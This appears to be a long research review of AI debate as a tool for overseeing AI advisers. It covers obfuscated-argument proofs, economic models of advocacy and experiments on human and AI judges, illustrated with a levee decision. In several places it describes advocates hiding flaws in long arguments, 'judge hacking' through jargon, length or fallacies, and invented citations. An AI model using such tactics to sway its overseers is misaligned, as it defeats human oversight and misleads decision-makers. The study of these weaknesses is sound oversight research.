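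The proof also shows that a good enough Bob exists, but it doesn't give a practical way to get one. It constructs him by a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training produces something similar. Bob's task also grows very quickly with the number of claims he has to consider at once. Part of the bound on his size is a factor of 64 when Alice splits a claim in two, and about a billion when she splits it into ten. Alice would therefore have to arrange the levee's 100 estimates in layers of small groups, and each extra layer makes it harder to tell honest play from dishonest play by the scores.

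An earlier version of the proof contained an error, which Irving acknowledged in the podcast interview. He said that a revision was coming and that the problem of obfuscated arguments was still unsolved. The July 2026 version corrects the main theorem by changing the definition of stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues now say that their method "mitigates" the problem, and leave experiments with language models to future work.

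Nobody appears to have tested the method with human judges either. In an online comment, Irving wrote that the experiments on supervising AI since the original paper had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. He hoped for more experiments with people and for sets of questions designed to elicit the problem. Until someone runs such tests, the scarcity of reports is weak evidence that the problem is rare.

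### What officials could ask for

Barnes and Christiano think a judge can still trust an argument if it is short enough that someone would find even one flaw, or robust enough that it would be wrong only if it had many flaws. Officials can ask their advisers for both kinds.

A limit on length makes checking much more effective. If the case for the levee rests on ten estimates, five random checks have a 50% chance of finding the bad one, compared with 5% if it rests on a hundred. But an advocate might meet the limit by packing thirty estimates into one line. Another reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that both sides write out their whole argument in language the judge understands, so that each can quote the other's unsupported statements. The reply was that this is close to how people would probably run debates in practice, but that it works only for arguments short enough to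 write down.

Sensitivity analysis can make a longer study more manageable. Aides change each estimate within a plausible range to see whether the recommendation changes. The levee's benefits exceed its costs by $50 million, so they can set aside any estimate that could not plausibly be off by that much. If eight remain, they can check all eight. The opposing advocate should help set the ranges, because an adviser who expects ground works to cost $3 million may give a range of $2 million to $5 million and so remove the estimate that is actually wrong from the list. The committee should also ask about combinations of estimates, because two that are each off by $30 million would change the recommendation together, though neither would alone.

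The most useful demand may be for a second way to estimate the same figure. In the levee debate, the opponent can already make a second estimate from the bills for the dozen finished levees. That estimate shows that something is wrong with the $400 million figure, even if nobody can find the bad item. The advocate for the levee then has to explain why building on this river should be so much cheaper, and the committee may be able to check that explanation. If each method has a 20% chance of being seriously wrong and the errors are independent, both will be wrong only 4% of the time. If both use the same list of clay prices, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the figure is right.

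Some debates will still end without an answer, and the committee should decide beforehand what to do in that case. If the default is not to build the levee, the adviser arguing against it can defeat any long study by insisting that the study must contain an error. If the default is to build, the adviser arguing for it can win by making the study too long to check. Prover-estimator debate rejects whatever the prover cannot establish. That is sensible for a developer deciding whether to trust an AI system's answer, but a town that rejects a good levee may flood. A better default would be an inexpensive step that produces new information, such as drilling under the riverbank, provided the town can safely wait for the results.

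The committee can also ask the opposing advocate how likely each of the 100 estimates is to be the flawed one. If the advocate mainly doubts four of them, the aides can check those first. If it doubts all 100 equally, checking a few more will not help, and the aides need another kind of evidence.

These demands will sometimes lead a committee to turn down good advice because it cannot check it. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments short or robust enough to meet such demands. An engineer with thirty years' experience may be right that the bank will not hold but have no argument that a layperson could verify.

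### Which policy analyses are most exposed

The reliability of an analysis depends more on its structure than on its length. Suppose a budget adds up 100 items of $4 million each, and each estimate is typically 10% too high or too low. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel, and the $400 million total is typically off by only about $4 million. But if every item uses the same forecast of construction prices and that forecast is 10% too low, the errors don't cancel, and the total is off by $40 million. Officials can trust a long sum more than a long chain of reasoning, as long as they check the assumptions that the items in the sum share.

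In pandemic models, a small early error can multiply. If infections double every five days and nothing slows the spread, 1,000 cases become about 4.1 million after sixty days. If they double every six days, they become about a million. An opponent may see that a projection is implausible without knowing whether the fault lies in the growth rate, the number of undetected cases or an assumption about how people will behave. New data arrive within weeks, which helps, but officials may have to decide whether to close schools before then. People who hear an alarming forecast may also stay at home, and the forecast then fails for a reason unrelated to any flaw in it.

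Macroeconomic models are probably the most vulnerable of the three to hidden flaws. In a model of a tax cut, household spending affects employment, which affects wages and prices, which affect interest rates and then spending again. A judge can't easily examine one equation in isolation, because its effect depends on the others. The result can be tested against only a few past recessions, and economists disagree about what caused them. An advocate can get a very different forecast by slightly adjusting several reasonable-looking assumptions, and its opponent may be unable to say which adjustment was the mistake.

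Climate analysis varies more. The conclusion that greenhouse gases warm the planet is robust because scientists reach it from temperature records, evidence about ancient climates and basic physics. An estimate of how high one river will rise in 2070 is more like a chain, in which each step takes the previous one as given. It depends on future emissions, how warming changes rainfall in that region and how much of the rain reaches the river. The levee committee needs this local figure, so a design that is worth building across the whole range of projected river heights would be a safer choice than one that is worth building only if a single projection is right.

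## Economic models of competing advocates

Economists have studied a simpler failure than the hidden flaw, that of an adviser who has a reason to withhold something the official needs to know. They built their models for lobbyists, lawyers and hired experts, who want a particular decision and choose their words to get it. The results depend heavily on whether the official can verify what she hears. She can verify a quarry's closure notice, for example, but not an engineer's feeling that a riverbank is weak.

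### Ten findings that an official can check

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) considered advisers who can hide evidence but cannot fake it. Suppose there are ten equally important findings about a levee bill, six for it and four against, and every adviser has all ten.

Suppose there are ten findings about a bill, six favourable and four unfavourable, and an advocate for the bill presents only the six. A naive official thinks all the evidence favours the bill. A more sophisticated official knows that there are ten findings and that the advocate would have shown her any that helped. She concludes that the other four are unfavourable, so she doesn't need an opposing advocate to reveal them. But she can draw this conclusion only if she knows how many findings exist, what the advocate wants and that the advocate has seen them all.

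If an opposing advocate presents the other four findings, even the naive official learns that the count is six to four. A second advocate for the bill would only show her the same six. The main advantage of opposed interests in the model is that the official needs to know much less in advance.

Silence is harder to interpret when an adviser may not have the evidence. *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) examines this problem. Suppose the sophisticated official thinks that each advocate misses a fifth of the findings, and that any finding is as likely to help the bill as to hurt it. If one advocate for the bill leaves a finding out, there is an 83% chance that it is unfavourable. If two such advocates searched independently and both left it out, the chance rises to 96%, because they would both leave out a favourable finding only if both had missed it.

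| Who argues | What they present | Naive official's count | Sophisticated official's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One advocate for the bill | 6 for | 6 to 0 | 6.7 to 3.3 |
| Two opposed advocates | 6 for, 4 against | 6 to 4 | 6 to 4 |
| Two advocates for the bill | 6 for | 6 to 0 | 6.2 to 3.8 |

A second adviser with the same bias therefore helps a sophisticated official a little, but only if the two search independently. Two copies of one AI system that overlook the same fifth would leave her estimate at 6.7 to 3.3.

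The result for opposed advocates holds only if, for each fact, at least one advocate wants the official to know it. Suppose six findings favor a bill and four count against it. If the official is only voting yes or no, the opponent gains nothing by presenting its four findings, because the official would support the bill anyway. The opponent has more reason to present them if the official is also deciding how much to spend.

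### Two partisans or one neutral investigator

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) argues that hiring two partisans can be cheaper for an official than hiring one neutral investigator to research both sides. In its model, the official cannot observe the effort that goes into research and can tie payment only to the decision she makes. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains why this makes a neutral investigator hard to motivate. If he finds a strong argument on each side, the two cancel out, and the decision is the same as if he had done nothing.

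Suppose an official can build a new levee, buy out the houses at risk or leave the old embankment alone. Researching the case for each change costs $10,000 and turns up a strong argument 40% of the time. She makes a change only if she hears a strong argument for that change and none for the other.

With two advocates, the decision-maker pays each a fee if she chooses its option. Each earns the fee 24% of the time, so about $41,700 just covers its $10,000 of research, and she spends $20,000 on average for both. A neutral investigator receives a fee if she makes either change. He earns it 40% of the time if he researches one option and 48% if he researches both. Because the second $10,000 of research raises his chance by only eight percentage points, the fee has to be $125,000 to persuade him to do it, and she spends $60,000 on average. If research succeeded at least half the time, no fee would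 persuade him to research both options.

This argument assumes that advocates' pay depends on the decision. An official who could see the quality of the research could pay for that instead. However, *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of the model, finds that partisans are cheaper even when contracts depend on the information they provide.

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, gave a different reason to prefer advocates that does not depend on the cost of research. He compared an arbitrator who hears two opposing parties with one who investigates for himself and is, on average, as well informed as the parties. Hearing the parties works better because the arbitrator can place the burden of proof on one of them.

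For example, the ground under the levee is equally likely to be firm or soft. The advocate for the levee has drilling results 80% of the time and its opponent has them 20% of the time. Each advocate shows the results only if they help its case. If neither shows any, there is an 80% chance that the ground is soft, because the advocate for the levee would probably have shown results if the ground were firm. An arbitrator who reasons this way is right 90% of the time. An arbitrator who investigates alone and gets the results half the time is right 75% of the time.

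To learn anything from an advocate's silence, the arbitrator has to know which side probably holds the evidence. If each advocate had the drilling results half the time, the arbitrator would learn nothing from silence, and hearing both would also give the right answer 75% of the time. Two AI systems searching the same documents are close to that case, so a committee should infer less from their silence than a court can from a company's failure to produce its own records.

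Partisans also choose unrepresentative evidence. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) modelled a court that relies on the most favourable evidence from each side, and a neutral investigator who averages the evidence. Suppose five similar levees cost $300 million, $380 million, $400 million, $420 million and $700 million. The advocates would cite the cheapest and the most expensive, and an official who took the midpoint would expect to pay $500 million, while the average of all five is $440 million. But interested parties may know of more levees than a neutral investigator does, and Kobayashi and Froeb found that neither system is always better.

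### Claims that nobody can check

Suppose an adviser is always biased towards a levee one metre higher than the official would choose, and she cannot check its claims. She subtracts a metre from its recommendation, so it adds another metre, and she subtracts that too. Precise advice stops being credible, though vague advice may still be informative. Economists call such unverifiable claims *cheap talk*.

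*A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) analyzes a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn. Consulting both is never better than consulting one if they are biased in the same direction, but it always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. Even then, a single round does not reveal everything the experts know, but a longer debate with rebuttals can. The experts in this model know the truth, and the decision-maker knows what each of them wants.

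Another solution is available when a decision has several parts. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that two experts can then reveal everything in almost all cases, however much their aims conflict with the decision-maker's. Suppose an insurer agrees with the official about how long the levee should be but wants it higher. A farmers' group agrees with her about the height but wants the levee to run a shorter distance. If she follows the insurer's advice on length and the farmers' advice on height, neither can gain by lying, because each influences only the part on which it agrees with her.

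More often, both advisers are biased on both questions. The official can still recover the truth if she knows the direction in which each one exaggerates. Say the insurer adds a metre of height for every kilometre of length it adds, and a builder adds a metre of height for every kilometre it removes. The insurer recommends 6 metres and 7 kilometres, and the builder 5 metres and 4 kilometres. Only a true answer of 4 metres and 5 kilometres fits both patterns.

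People do not seem to reason like this without help. Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, tested Battaglini's idea in a laboratory, where participants had to pick the right point out of 129,600. When each expert shared the decision-maker's aims on one issue, just under a quarter of the choices were exactly right and many more were close. When both experts were biased on both issues, decision-makers learned much less from the advice. The experts exaggerated consistently, so the answer could still be worked out from what they said, but the decision-makers treated the two issues as separate problems. In the levee example, they would probably have picked a length between the two recommendations and a height a little below the lower one. Vespa and Wilson suggest framing the debate so that each expert can be trusted on one issue. This would be easier with human lobbyists,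 whose aims an official knows fairly well, than with AI systems, whose leanings may be unclear even to their developers.

A second adviser can also make the first one less truthful. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a loyal adviser, a better-informed expert with different aims, or both. A simplified version, in which everyone is equally well informed, shows why she might leave out the loyal adviser. The leader sets spending on a scale from 0 to 100. She and the two advisers each have one piece of evidence that points up or down, and the expert wants spending 11 points higher than she does.

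If she consults only the expert, his report moves her choice by 25 points. When his evidence favors lower spending, telling the truth leaves spending 11 points below what he wants, but lying would leave it 14 points above, so he tells the truth. If the loyal adviser reports too, the expert's report moves her choice by only 20 points. Lying would then leave spending 9 points too high for him, which he prefers to 11 points too low, so he lies.

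The leader may therefore do best to consult the expert alone. If his aims move further from hers, he will lie even when consulted alone, and she should rely on the loyal adviser. Migrow and colleagues also consider a leader who is unsure what the expert wants, as an official might be about an AI system's aims. If he is more likely to share her aims, consulting both can be justified. In all these cases the danger comes from claims she cannot check, so asking for verifiable evidence may be more useful than adding another opinion.

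### When more competition reveals less

Even when their evidence is honest, rivals may prefer to leave a question unexamined. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives the example of two companies that each sell a drug with a 20% chance of working for a given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work. Each company decides whether to let patients find out if its drug works for them.

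If neither company reveals its information, each sells to 25% of patients. If both do, each sells to 34%. If only one does, it sells to 20% and its rival sells to 40%. Each company therefore sells more by keeping quiet, whatever the other does, and patients learn nothing. If the companies planned their disclosures together to maximise total sales, they would reveal everything.

The problem disappears if each company can also test its rival's drug. Gentzkow and Kamenica proved more generally that competition cannot reveal less than collusion if each adviser, acting alone, could reveal as much as all of them together. A committee comparing a levee with a buyout should therefore give both advocates the full records on both options. If each advocate sees only the records on its own proposal, the committee may learn less than it would from advisers who work together.

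Their theorem assumes that evidence is free, that the advisers present it at the same time and that the official can absorb all of it. When the advisers speak in turn, one may withhold a useful fact because it would provoke a damaging reply. When disclosing evidence is costly, each may disclose less because it expects the other to disclose more. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that an extra adviser can then leave the decision-maker worse off.

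Officials' limited attention is the most obvious problem with AI advocates, which can produce text almost without limit. Suppose the advocate for the levee adds 200 true but trivial findings to the original ten, and the official has time to read only ten of the 210, which she picks at random. She has only an 18% chance of seeing any of the four findings against the bill. A cap on the number of findings would force each side to choose its best.

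Cross-examining an opponent can also make decisions worse. In Fluet and Lanzi's (2021) courtroom model, one party cross-examines the other to show that it is withholding something. This led both parties to gather less information and too often made honest ones look deceitful. Letting a party's own advocate question it again afterwards brought out more information but did not always improve decisions. In an AI debate, the comparable safeguard is a right of reply after each challenge.

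Unequal resources between advocates are a further difficulty. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, found that adversarial trials achieve any given level of justice at lower social cost, but that the parties' wealth limits what they spend on investigation. An inquisitorial system lets the state control that spending. A committee that supplies both AI advocates has similar control, because it can give them equally capable models and the same computing budget. It loses that control if an outside party, such as a construction company, brings its own, stronger system.

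### What replaces an AI advocate's fee

Advocates in these models care about the decision, whereas a commercial chatbot gains nothing by winning. The results apply to chatbots only if an instruction to oppose a levee bill is enough to make a chatbot search for and present evidence much as a motivated opponent would. Staff could test this by giving the chatbot a file of ten known findings, four of them against the bill, and counting how many of those four it uses.

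Dewatripont and Tirole's case for partisans is weaker for AI advisers. A committee can ask one AI system to research both options at little extra cost, and can often inspect the searches it ran, so the committee doesn't have to base payment on results. A neutral system might still have a similar problem to the investigator's. If its developer trained it on users' ratings, and users prefer a clear recommendation, each good counterargument it finds could make its answer less popular. Assigning sides would then help, because the opposing advocate's task is to find strong arguments against the levee.

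The companies behind the systems have interests too. Two rival vendors may both oppose a bill that would require licenses for AI models. If their opposition affects their systems, the official may hear two advisers biased against the bill, even though she has told one to support it. Models from different vendors may also share errors unrelated to anyone's interests.

Finally, the results for verifiable evidence assume that advocates cannot invent it. AI systems sometimes cite documents that do not exist, and an opponent can expose only the false citations it notices. If the advisers present six findings for the bill and four against, an aide therefore has to look up all ten before the totals are useful.

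## Experiments on whether debate makes human judges more accurate

Debate between AI advisers is of little use if the official believes the wrong one. Since 2022, several teams have measured how often people pick the right answer after a debate, using questions whose answers the researchers already know.

### How the experiments work

A typical question has one right answer and one wrong answer, so a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The judge should know little about the subject, or her choice will show only what she knew beforehand. Researchers arrange this by hiding from her a text that the advocates can read, or by choosing topics that few people know about. After the debate, she picks an answer and often says how confident she is.

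To measure what debate adds, researchers give other judges the same kind of question with either no help or consultancy, in which a single adviser is wrong half the time. Some researchers also ask judges for an answer before the debate, to count how many the debate moves towards the truth and how many it moves away.

### Stories the judge has not read

Two early experiments found no benefit from debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to answer a question about a science fiction story of about 5,000 words. Some workers also saw short passages that writers had chosen to support each answer, and others saw both the passages and the writers' arguments. The passages made workers more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

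Each writer had argued without replying to the other, so the team tried again with replies. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), judges had up to five minutes and could decline to answer. They were right 75% of the time with the passages alone and 72% when they also read the arguments and replies, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

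Debate did better when the judge could not see the story. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, people played every role, many of them from New York University's debating team. The advocates had read the story and could reveal short quotes, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, although the average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story. When GPT-4 replaced the human advocates, the advantage disappeared, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated its quotes, and judges thought it answered its opponent poorly.

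A few months later, AI advocates were good enough to help human judges. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 drafts of each argument and used the one that a model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. In debates, they were equally accurate whether or not they could question the advocates. In separate tests with an AI judge, more persuasive advocates made the judge more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. If people respond in the same way, debate will become more useful as AI advisers become more persuasive.

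Hiding the text from judges probably explains much of the difference from the 2022 results. Parrish and colleagues' judges could skim the story and had the key passages, so the arguments could add little. In the later experiments, judges learned about the story only through the advocates. Neither later team gave human judges both sides' quotes without the arguments, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the arguments and how much from the quotes.

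Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotes, the advocate for the wrong answer could invent a different story. In the levee debate, software could also check that a quoted line appears in the 300-page report, but not whether the line is true. This problem doesn't arise with fiction, because the text determines what happened in the story.

Many of the judges' mistakes look avoidable. In a third of the human debates that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' experiment, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing her mind, before either debater could respond to her new reasoning. Requiring one more round after any change of mind would be a simple remedy. In 46% of the debates judged wrongly, the honest debater had missed important evidence, which is harder for a committee to prevent.

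### Judges who already have a view

Legislators may have strong feelings about the subject of a debate, such as a levee they campaigned for, that judges wouldn't have about a science fiction story they hadn't read. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues therefore screened 650 people in the United States and chose 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks do. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over each claim for three rounds, citing sources the researchers had supplied, and the judges could ask questions. Each judge took part in several sessions, for a total of 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

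| Judges | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before consultancy | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Much of its advantage over consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser, came from mainstream judges keeping answers that were already right. They were talked out of a right answer in 23% of consultancy sessions, compared with 9% of debate sessions. Sceptics improved with both methods, and the difference between their gains could be due to chance.

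The experiment is a fairly mild test of bias, because mainstream judges and sceptics started out almost equally accurate. This is presumably because a general opinion about the pandemic has little bearing on questions about cloth masks. A member who wants the levee has a more direct reason to believe the lower cost estimate. The 448 debates also had only 68 judges, so they are weaker evidence than debates with 448 separate judges would be.

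### When the single adviser is usually right

Many real advisers are right more than half the time, and the COVID-19 results give a rough idea of how much this matters. Judges were right in 84% of consultancies when the adviser was right and in 37% when it was wrong. If they responded the same way to more reliable advisers, an adviser that was right 70% of the time would leave them as accurate as debate did. With an adviser that was right 90% of the time, they would be right 79% of the time, compared with 90% if they always believed it.

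In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a more realistic adviser. They told 192 people that an AI system was correct most of the time but not always, and gave each person four questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. The system's own answer was right on three of the four. Everyone could question the system, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers.

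Those who read both sides were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Always accepting the system's answer would have been right 75% of the time. Reading both sides made people less inclined to follow the system, which helped on the questions it had got wrong. Neither side replied to the other, so a full debate might have helped more. Still, a committee probably has most to gain from debate on subjects where a single AI adviser often makes mistakes, or where accepting a wrong answer would do much more harm than rejecting a right one.

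### Ten unfamiliar technologies

Carro and colleagues reported the largest of these experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). Each of the 507 participants, recruited online, answered questions about one of ten technologies, such as quantum computers, supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs.

Participants first chose between two statements. In one example, the first statement was that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second was that the country paid for research into such flights and concluded that they were not viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words, and participants chose again. Participants were told not to look anything up. Others questioned a single adviser for three rounds,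 and some discussed the debate before giving a final answer.

| How people judged | Number | Right before | Right after debate or adviser | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, after a debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Alone, after a single adviser | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Alone, after a debate on a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
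| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote of three after a debate | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Vote of three weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

Of the 92 people who judged a debate alone, 19 switched to the right statement and 4 switched away from it. If debate had no effect, a result this lopsided would occur about 3% of the time, even after correcting for the number of comparisons the researchers made. The single adviser moved 16 people towards the right statement and 18 away from it.

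Before the debate, people were right only 41% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. About half of them had a wrong general idea of their technology, and the researchers had written each false statement to fit that idea. For example, someone who thinks that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will doubt that a government banned supersonic airliners. People with the wrong idea went from 20% right before the debate to 44% after it, while the rest went from 62% to 70%. These subgroups had only 45 and 47 people, so neither change is statistically reliable by itself.

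The 92 people also happened to start about ten points lower than the other groups, and no group answered the same question twice without help. Part of their improvement may therefore be regression to the mean, since scores that are low by chance tend to rise on a second try. The people who went on to a discussion had also read a debate about the question they had just answered. With them included, 324 people went from 48.5% right to 58.6%. That gain of about ten points is probably a better estimate than the sixteen in the main result.

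The samples are too small for precise comparisons. With 92 judges, an observed accuracy of 58% could reflect a true accuracy from about 47% to 68%. Final accuracy was nine points higher after debate than after the single adviser, but a gap of that size could be due to chance. The main evidence that debate helped is the number of judges who changed their minds in the right direction.

### Confidence and related questions

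A single adviser made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 57 to 73, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after a debate. So a committee that felt well briefed after questioning one AI system would have little reason to trust that feeling.

Confidence was more informative after a debate. Among people who had read a debate, 61% were right overall, but those who rated their confidence at 75 or more were right 74% of the time. Raising the cut-off to 85 increased accuracy only to 75% and left just 28% of the judgments. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern with higher accuracy, as their judges were right 94% of the time when they were at least 75% confident after a debate. A committee could ask its members to rate their confidence and send the question back for more evidence when most ratings are low. It should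 not take high ratings literally, since Michael and colleagues' judges were right in only 88% of the debates where they claimed at least 95% confidence.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate improves people's understanding of a subject or only their answer to one question. After the debate about the 1970s ban, for instance, they might ask whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was carrying paying passengers or on a test flight. People answered these related questions correctly 58% of the time, about the same as the questions debated.

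The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the evidence is weak. The result is not clearly better than guessing, and the first and second questions may have differed in difficulty. The researchers had also told the advocates to argue from a general claim about the technology, such as that supersonic aircraft exist, and anyone who accepted that claim could use it to answer most of the next question. The committee's advocates might not disagree about anything so general. They might dispute whether a quarry has reopened, for example, and learning the answer would not help a member assess flood risk.

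### Votes and discussions

Simulated majority voting gave some of the best results. The researchers sorted people who had separately read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted what each majority had chosen. Accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident people raised the final figure to 65.3%, a gain of only two groups.

Voting raised accuracy by little more than would be expected from combining independent judgments. If each person is right 58.6% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 63% of the time. On the same assumptions, a committee of 21 officials would be right 79% of the time.

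But voting also magnifies shared errors. In half of the groups, most members had started with the wrong general idea of the technology. Their majorities were right 19% of the time before the debate and 42% after it. If 21 members are each right 44% of the time, like the people with the wrong idea in the main debate group, their majority is right only about 30% of the time. A committee controlled by one party could easily be in this position, since its members may share a mistaken belief.

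Discussion did not make participants more accurate. Small groups talked in an online chat for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator who encouraged everyone to contribute. Accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, a difference of one person, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Other participants joined a chat with two AI models that argued for opposite statements, and three more of the 105 ended up right. A few minutes of typing with strangers is a weak test of deliberation, and citizens' assemblies give their members far more time. Still, the result suggests that a committee should record members' individual judgments before they talk, because discussion may make them more certain without making them more accurate.

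### AI models as judges

An official might want an AI model to read the debate and pick the winner. In the COVID-19 experiment, GPT-4o was about as accurate as human judges (69.8% compared with 70.1%). Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when the researchers told it to judge as a person with a particular age, political outlook and set of beliefs about the pandemic. The researchers see this as a promising way to supervise AI systems.

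Carro and colleagues, who collected over 75,000 judgments from AI models, are more doubtful. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after it read debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. Most of the models knew far more about the ten technologies than the human participants did, probably because the facts were in their training data. A judge that already knows the answer has little to gain from a debate, which can also introduce doubts. The good scores in the COVID-19 experiment may also partly reflect what GPT-4o had learned in training.

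To imitate mistaken judges, the researchers instructed models to hold a false general belief. Debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8% and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told each model both to answer from its assigned viewpoint and to change its mind if it read good enough arguments. A model that stuck to the false belief may only have been following the first instruction.

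The smaller models' verdicts also depended heavily on which argument came first. Gemma-3-4B, with no assigned belief, was right 68% of the time when the correct side came first and 27% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect. It helps to run an AI judge twice, once in each order, because a verdict that changes with the order is not trustworthy.

When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 judged debates and had to agree on a verdict, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%, because some panels that had mostly chosen the right answer ended up with a wrong one or failed to agree. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven that mixed several companies' models. The researchers had also given the members of the mixed panels different personal backgrounds to imitate, so it is unclear whether the variety of models caused the improvement. Panels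 of seven were not reliably better than panels of three.

### From online volunteers to a committee

After a 600-word debate, the human judges in the technology experiment answered correctly about 59% of the time. At that rate, a committee that decided ten such questions could expect to get about four wrong. That is much too unreliable for a decision about a levee, even if members would have done worse without help.

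The judges of the story debates reached 84% and 88% accuracy, but the experiments differ in too many ways to show why. Those judges were given verified quotes. Many of Michael and colleagues' judges were experienced debaters, and they learned the right answer after each session. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept the best 21. These differences suggest that a committee could try having staff confirm every quotation and letting members practise on questions with known answers. Participants in the technology experiment could not check anything, whereas a committee's aides can telephone people to check claims.

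Other differences make the committee's task harder. In all these experiments, the judge knew that one of the two answers was right. The levee may cost neither $400 million nor $600 million, so a committee that picks the better advocate can still be wrong by a wide margin. It may also be easier to argue truthfully about questions with established answers than about a forecast. Even so, no outside experts had checked the statements about the ten technologies.

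An advocate with 300 words in total can also make only a few claims, and its opponent can address most of them. The results therefore provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments, which need enough length to hide a flaw among, say, a hundred reasonable estimates. No one had trained the advocates in the technology experiment to exploit the weaknesses of human judges, which a system rewarded for winning might learn to do.

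Officials might do better or worse than online volunteers. They have staff, more time and a stronger reason to care about the answer. But they also have public positions to defend, while volunteers can change their minds in a survey without consequence.

A legislature could test whether debate makes its aides' cost estimates more accurate by using old projects whose final costs are known. It could give some aides a debate about each project and others a single report from an ordinary AI system, then compare both groups' estimates with the actual costs. The single system should be free to give its best answer, because that is the advice the committee would receive without a debate. The projects should be obscure enough that neither the aides nor the AI systems already know how they turned out.

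## Experiments on what sways judges besides the merits

Even in the most successful of these experiments, human judges sided with the wrong advocate about one time in eight. Random mistakes favour each side equally often, so a vote among several judges cancels many of them. Predictable mistakes are more dangerous because an advocate can exploit them. If committee members tend to believe whoever uses the most engineering terms, for example, an advocate can win by using more of them. This is called judge hacking, and an AI system can do it without intending to deceive. If its developer trained it on people's ratings, it may have learned whatever style people reward.

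### Style of argument

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether style can decide a debate. They used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI advocate accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers most often blamed. Each of 369 people read one debate without having read the story, then chose which suspect was guilty, earning an extra 50 cents if they were right.

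Each advocate spoke three times, first to set out facts, then to argue, and then to reply. The researchers rewrote one side's argument and reply to use one of four techniques. They did this equally often for the true and false sides, so any shift in judgment measures the effect of the technique rather than the truth.

| Technique | What the advocate did | Shift towards that side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
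| Anchoring | Rearranged earlier facts to exploit the pull of first impressions | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used flawed reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal-sounding words that added no information | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | Wrote more and gave an extra reason | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
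| All four together | | 8.6 points | 2.9 to 14.2 |

If judges would otherwise split evenly, a shift of 8.6 points gives about 59% of them to the side using the technique. No single technique had a statistically significant effect, and the differences between the four could easily be due to chance. A committee therefore can't use the experiment to decide whether to worry more about length or about jargon. The length result also may not show a bias at all, since the longer version contained an additional reason.

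The shift is probably larger than ordinary rhetoric would produce, because the researchers screened the rewritten debates before showing them to people. Six AI models judged each debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away.

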